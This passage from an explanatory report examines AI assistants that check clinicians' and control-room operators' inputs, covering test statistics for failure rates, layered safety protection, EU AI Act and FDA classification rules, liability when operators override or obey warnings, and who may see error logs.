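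After release, developers can repeat the tests with planted errors whenever the software or the equipment changes. They can also track the rate of warnings per 1,000 inputs. If the rate doubles in the week after a hospital changes the concentration of a drug, a likely cause is drift, meaning that current inputs no longer resemble those the assistant was built to check. A steady rate doesn't prove that the assistant still works, because it may be missing a new kind of error without producing any warnings. Reviewers should therefore continue to check samples of the inputs it accepts.

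### How many trials are enough?

Even a test without a single failure leaves some uncertainty. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in n trials, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

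| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so demonstrating a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 trials. The Korean anticoagulant assistant made 120 catches without a miss, which puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 2.5% (3/120).

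Only wrong inputs count as trials when measuring how often the assistant misses errors. Clinicians at the Chicago hospital described earlier voided 28,695 orders in six years. Even if all of those orders had been true errors, the hospital would have needed more than six years to collect 30,000 errors, and the assistant would have had to catch every one. Updating the assistant during that time would, strictly speaking, restart the count.

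The trials also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the assistant. Thirty thousand routine inputs provide almost no evidence about emergencies. Planted errors can provide enough test cases, but only if they resemble real errors.

Testing an assistant for long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate is impractical. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, of operation without a failure. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but not enough for a system that only a few plants use. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) cites two 1993 papers showing that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for safety-critical software. In 2024, the three nuclear regulators wrote that no method existed for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component.

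### Bye's argument for conventional protection

Bye, who works on nuclear control rooms at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, says an AI developer may be satisfied with answers that are right 94% of the time, which means 60,000 wrong answers in a million. He says nuclear process control needs failure rates "in the area of 10E-6". He presumably means one in a million, although the notation strictly means one in 100,000. He doesn't specify whether the rate is per hour or per use.

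Bye argues that new technology is no reason to change this requirement. But he doesn't conclude that plants must wait for an AI that meets it. He starts from the US regulator's definition of risk, which covers what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

If engineers confine the AI to a narrow task with limited inputs and outputs, they can test how it fails and how often. One example is a learned controller that keeps a chemical tank at the right level. If the controller fails, separate conventional safety systems limit the consequences. Engineers can then base the claim that the plant is safe on those systems instead of on the AI.

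Winther and Fredriksen, whose work Bye draws on, illustrate the idea with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control, while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI performs poorly, the collision avoidance system will intervene more often, which makes the car less reliable but not necessarily less safe.

The protection must not depend on the AI it guards against. It also needs stronger evidence that it works, so *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers it reasonable to keep AI out of such protection.

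### Does an advisory tool need the same standard?

A checking assistant doesn't control anything, so it might seem to need much less reliability. Suppose one input in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, 90% of these errors are corrected because of the assistant, and the conventional protection fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, the probability that an input causes an accident is

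0.001 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0000001, or one in 10 million.

With only the operator and the conventional protection, the chance of an accident would be one in a million, which already meets Bye's standard. Adding the assistant makes accidents ten times rarer, even though it misses one error in ten.

The assistant improves safety only if it doesn't weaken the other protections. In this example, the benefit disappears if operators make ten times as many errors, or if false alarms lead them to change about one correct input in 1,000 to a wrong one. Multiplying the failure probabilities of the assistant and the protection is also invalid if both use the same sensor.

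Winther and Fredriksen leave interaction between people and AI out of their argument, so it doesn't cover errors an assistant causes by misleading the operator. Bye raises the problem by asking whether there can be "human oversight without human insight". An operator who can't judge whether a warning is right may have little choice but to obey or ignore it.

According to the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper, developers deciding how strict to make the standard should consider whether a tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether people can verify its output by other means. A read-only assistant can miss errors, but it can introduce them only through the operator. Whether the operator can verify a warning depends largely on how much time there is.

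If people can check the AI's output before acting on it, but an unnoticed error could seriously affect safety, the regulators call for a robust verification process. If there is no time to check, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to limit the damage. The regulators don't exempt advisory tools from existing standards. For an AI that helps control-room operators make decisions, they would expect the plant to apply the closest available standards and identify what those standards don't cover.

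An advisory assistant can therefore be acceptable even if it fails much more often than one time in a million, provided that operators have time to verify its warnings and an independent system protects the plant if they make a mistake. The assistant should be more reliable if managers use it to justify removing another safeguard, such as a second person's check, because the safety claim then depends partly on the AI. It should also be more reliable in hospitals, where many drug orders have no equivalent of a reactor's automatic shutdown. If a false warning persuades a doctor to change a correct dose, a pharmacist or nurse may be the only remaining protection.

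## Who is responsible, and what do the rules require?

The legal standard for a checking assistant depends on where operators use it and what its maker says it is for. Regulators have written few rules specifically about software that checks operators' inputs, so makers and employers have to work out how broader rules apply.

### When the EU treats a checker as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, whose makers must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. A system may also qualify because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes safety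 components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not air or rail traffic.

The Act covers only software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, so it would cover a learned outlier detector but probably not a fixed limit on lye.

A safety component is one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the first part of this definition. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a safety function must now be part of the system's intended purpose, and systems meant solely to assist users don't have a safety function. A maker that advertises a checking assistant as protection against overdoses will struggle to argue that it is meant solely to assist users, because the Commission counts promotional material as evidence of intended purpose.

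The second part of the definition doesn't depend on the maker's intentions. The European Commission counts both misses and false alarms as malfunctions, but they meet the definition only if they increase the danger. A miss leaves operators no worse off than they would be without the assistant, unless they have come to rely on it. A false alarm can increase the danger by persuading somebody to change a correct dose.

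The draft guidelines are narrower for infrastructure. The software must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, which excludes tools that only inform or support people. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. Even then, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that the system is high-risk only if a member state has designated its user as a "critical entity". The same lye checker could therefore be high-risk at one waterworks and not at another.

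The European Commission gives several examples from electricity grids, three of which resemble checking assistants:

| What the AI does | High-risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Warns the control centre of a likely outage, so that an operator can switch loads | No |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |

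The first and third examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission excludes the second from the high-risk category because the system is one precaution among several and leaves the action to the operator. The same reasoning would exclude most control-room checkers. Yet elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, and that a maker can't avoid the category just by requiring a person to take part.

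Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act. An AI that checks drug orders could therefore face stricter rules than one that checks commands at a power station.

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to rail and some other sectors, so the detailed requirements have to come from each sector's own law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

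### The exemption for detecting deviations

Article 6(3) lets makers exempt some Annex III systems. One of its four conditions covers software that detects deviations from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This sounds like a description of outlier detection, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly:

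- The person must have finished every step of the assessment.
- The software may compare the decision with earlier ones, but may not propose a new assessment based on them.
- Any change must follow a "meaningful and comprehensive" human review, so the software has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it.

A tool that reviews last week's settings fits these conditions well. One that warns before a setting takes effect fits them less clearly. An operator who has typed 400 has arguably completed the assessment, even though the flow hasn't changed yet. But the Commission's example is a tool that analyses officials' past decisions "without proposing outcomes on live cases", and a warning that suggests 40 instead of 400 does propose an outcome. The operator may also look at the pop-up for only two seconds, which is hardly a comprehensive review.

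Another condition covers software that improves the result of a completed human activity. The Commission's examples include tools that flag errors or contradictions in finished work. However, the improvement must not make the result materially different, as cutting a flow to a tenth would. A warning that only prompts the operator to check a value is more likely to qualify for either exemption than one that supplies the correction, although the correction may be more useful to the operator.

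The exemption does not apply to medical devices and other regulated products, or to software that profiles people. An assistant that used operators' past behaviour to predict which of them were error-prone would probably not qualify. A maker that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system.

The exemption may seldom matter in control rooms. McCann FitzGerald points out that software which directly protects infrastructure does more than the exemption allows. Other control-room software generally isn't high-risk, so it doesn't need the exemption.

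### Human oversight, and when the rules apply

If a checking assistant is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The maker must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

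A checking assistant that allows overrides meets part of this requirement. But requiring awareness is only a modest safeguard, since telling people to verify an aid's instructions made little difference in Skitka's experiment.

None of these obligations applies yet. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For AI in medical devices, machinery and aviation equipment, the date is 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Annex III systems already in use by their deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. It isn't clear whether retraining an outlier detector on new data would be a significant change.

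The draft guidelines don't settle these questions. The Commission published them in May 2026, before the definition of a safety component changed, and invited comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Such guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

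### Urgent warnings and the FDA

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a guideline.
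3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on which clinical software counts as a medical device. Under the guidance, software that checks an order for known drug interactions or allergies can fall outside device regulation, but software that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm about a possible stroke or sepsis is a device.

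Time matters because of the fourth condition. A doctor ordering tomorrow's tablets has time to read the reason for a warning and look up the source, but a nurse with a few seconds to correct a running infusion doesn't. Clinicians are least able to verify urgent warnings, even though these can do the most good. The FDA therefore regulates software for time-critical decisions even if it displays the reasons for its warnings.

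The January revision helps checkers that suggest a correction. Under earlier guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A warning that a dose has an extra zero might qualify. An LLM's objection to a diagnosis is less certain to qualify, because the reason the LLM displays may not be the real basis for its output.

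Hospitals can use software without any FDA review if it falls outside the definition of a medical device. Their own tests in shadow mode may then be the only independent check on it.

### Control rooms, cockpits and reactors

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise plants to use AI only where the benefit outweighs the added risk, to keep people involved in safety decisions, and to have a way to run the plant if the AI fails. They also warn that operators may lose skills and be distracted by false alarms.

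The agencies are particularly doubtful about LLMs, which they say almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings. A checking assistant doesn't make those decisions, so the guidance doesn't rule one out. The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI lasting access to that network, which suits an assistant with read-only access. The guidance is voluntary, though a court or insurer might treat it as evidence of what a careful plant owner would have done.

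The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed standards for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover AI that assists people, which would include a readback checker, and AI that works with people as part of a team. The proposal is a step towards rules that aviation authorities could apply, and it doesn't approve any particular product.

Nuclear regulators have mostly extended their existing approach to AI. The clearest joint statement is still the 2024 paper by the Canadian, British and US regulators, which offers principles but creates no new requirements. Adelard's report for the British regulator isn't a rule either. A plant that wants to install a checking assistant still has to justify it under its existing licence.

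### When an operator overrides a correct warning

Suppose an assistant correctly warns that a dose is ten times too high, the doctor overrides the warning, and the patient dies. The doctor may be liable for negligence if a reasonably careful doctor would have heeded the warning. The assistant's log makes negligence easier to prove because it records what the doctor saw and when they dismissed it.

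A Tennessee case shows that an individual operator can be held criminally responsible for a fatal mistake. In December 2017 a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, looked for the sedative Versed in an electronic medicine cabinet. She typed "VE", used the override function, and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Prosecutors said she had missed several warnings, while her lawyers said that nurses at the hospital used the override routinely. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The cabinet used conventional software, but a similar dispute could arise over whether an operator is to blame for missing an AI's warning.

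Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI's warning might affect a civil case. They asked members of the public to judge an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too.

The doctor's best defence may be that dismissing a warning isn't obviously careless when 92% of the assistant's warnings are false. This argument shifts attention to the employer, which chose the software and could have known its false alarm rate. Employers are usually liable for staff negligence in the course of their work, and may also be negligent if they ignore evidence of alert fatigue. After the Citigroup trade, for example, regulators fined the bank over its controls.

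The maker has a good defence if the warning was right, but how the software presented it also matters. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A victim must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless, and a court can consider the product's presentation and instructions. Hiding a correct warning deep in a long pop-up might therefore count as a defect. If a defect and the doctor's negligence both contributed to the injury, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor.

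Courts divided responsibility in this way after an earlier accident. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. A Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company. Spanish courts later ordered two companies behind the collision-avoidance system to compensate some of the victims' families, even though the system had given the crew the right advice.

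### When an operator obeys a false warning

Suppose an assistant warns that a correct dose of an anticoagulant is too high. The doctor lowers the dose, and the patient has a stroke. The doctor can't simply blame the software, because the decision was theirs. A court would probably ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed the assistant's error, and whether there was time to check.

The employer's position depends partly on what it knew. A hospital that had tested the assistant on its own patients and trained its staff would be easier to defend than one that had received complaints about the same false warning for months. A hospital that had disciplined doctors for overriding the assistant would also be harder to defend, since it would have encouraged the obedience that caused the harm.

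The claim against the maker is more direct here than in the first case, because its product gave wrong advice. But no checker is right every time, and a court would have to decide what error rate people are entitled to expect. Makers can also point to contracts that require clinicians to verify the output. Such a contract may determine who pays in the end, but under the EU directive it can't remove the maker's liability to an injured patient.

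US law is less settled. Courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though this can vary by state. A maker might also argue that the doctor, as the informed expert, was responsible for protecting the patient. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Few courts anywhere have ruled on harm from an AI that checks someone's decision, so this analysis relies on analogies with older products.

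The law may also encourage doctors to follow an AI's advice. In an experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) with about 2,000 US adults, participants judged doctors more favourably if they accepted an AI's advice to give standard treatment than if they rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual treatment did not protect doctors in the same way. Together with Bernstein's result, this gives a doctor who is unsure about a warning a selfish reason to comply. Doctors would then heed a larger share of true warnings, but a larger share of false alarms would also lead them to change a correct input to a wrong one.

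### Who should see the records?

A checking assistant records each suspected error, with the time and usually the operator's name. These records are valuable for safety because they include errors that operators corrected before any harm occurred, which few people would otherwise report. They can also reveal bad design, as the withdrawn naloxone orders at the Chicago hospital may have done.

The objection is that employers can use the same list to monitor and punish people. The list is also poor evidence of who makes errors. Suppose two doctors each enter 5,000 orders a year, five of them wrong, and the assistant catches 90% of the errors. One doctor treats ordinary patients, and the assistant flags 1% of her correct orders. The other treats unusual cases, and it flags 3% of his. She gets about 54 warnings a year and he gets about 154, although they make the same number of errors.

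Doctors who expect punishment may change a correct order to keep their record clean, or avoid the software. Fear of blame can also stop people from sharing information about errors, as it reportedly has at some nuclear plants. After Vaught's conviction, nursing organizations warned that nurses would become less willing to report mistakes.

The AI Act gives employers some reason to keep error warnings separate from performance evaluation. Software that monitors or evaluates workers' performance is listed in Annex III and is therefore normally high-risk. The European Commission excludes from this category tools that help workers by flagging possible errors, provided they inform only the worker. It also excludes systems that employers use purely for safety. Neither exclusion covers an assistant that also feeds its warnings into annual appraisals.

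Many useful designs fall between these. When a colleague must release a hold, that colleague learns of the suspected error. If a European clinic gave clinicians feedback on their unresolved red warnings, as Penda did, that might count as evaluating performance. Yet this feedback was part of the effort that made AI Consult more effective, so a complete ban on sharing such records could leave patients worse off.

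Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many airlines routinely analyse flight recorder data to find risky patterns, such as approaches that are too fast. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines often let only a small group, which may include a pilots' union representative, identify the crew. These programmes are the closest model for a checking assistant because the data is recorded automatically, so nobody has to report their own mistakes.

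Other protections apply only if someone reports the event. Pilots and controllers who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. EU law limits when employers can punish aviation staff over reported occurrences, but doesn't protect gross negligence or deliberate violations.

Health care has weaker protection for automatic records. A US law from 2005 keeps information confidential if a hospital prepares it for a patient safety organization, a body that analyses errors. The law doesn't cover the original medical record or data the hospital collects for other purposes, so a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain an ordinary log of overridden warnings. In England, the national body that investigates patient safety can keep what staff tell it confidential, with limited exceptions, but this protection doesn't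 extend to every hospital's software logs.

A hospital could follow the airlines by giving named records only to a small safety team and department totals to managers. It would still have to keep the original records for a while, because investigators may need them after a death and the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The hospital should therefore tell staff before the assistant goes live who can open the records and why, and it shouldn't promise that a court will never see them.
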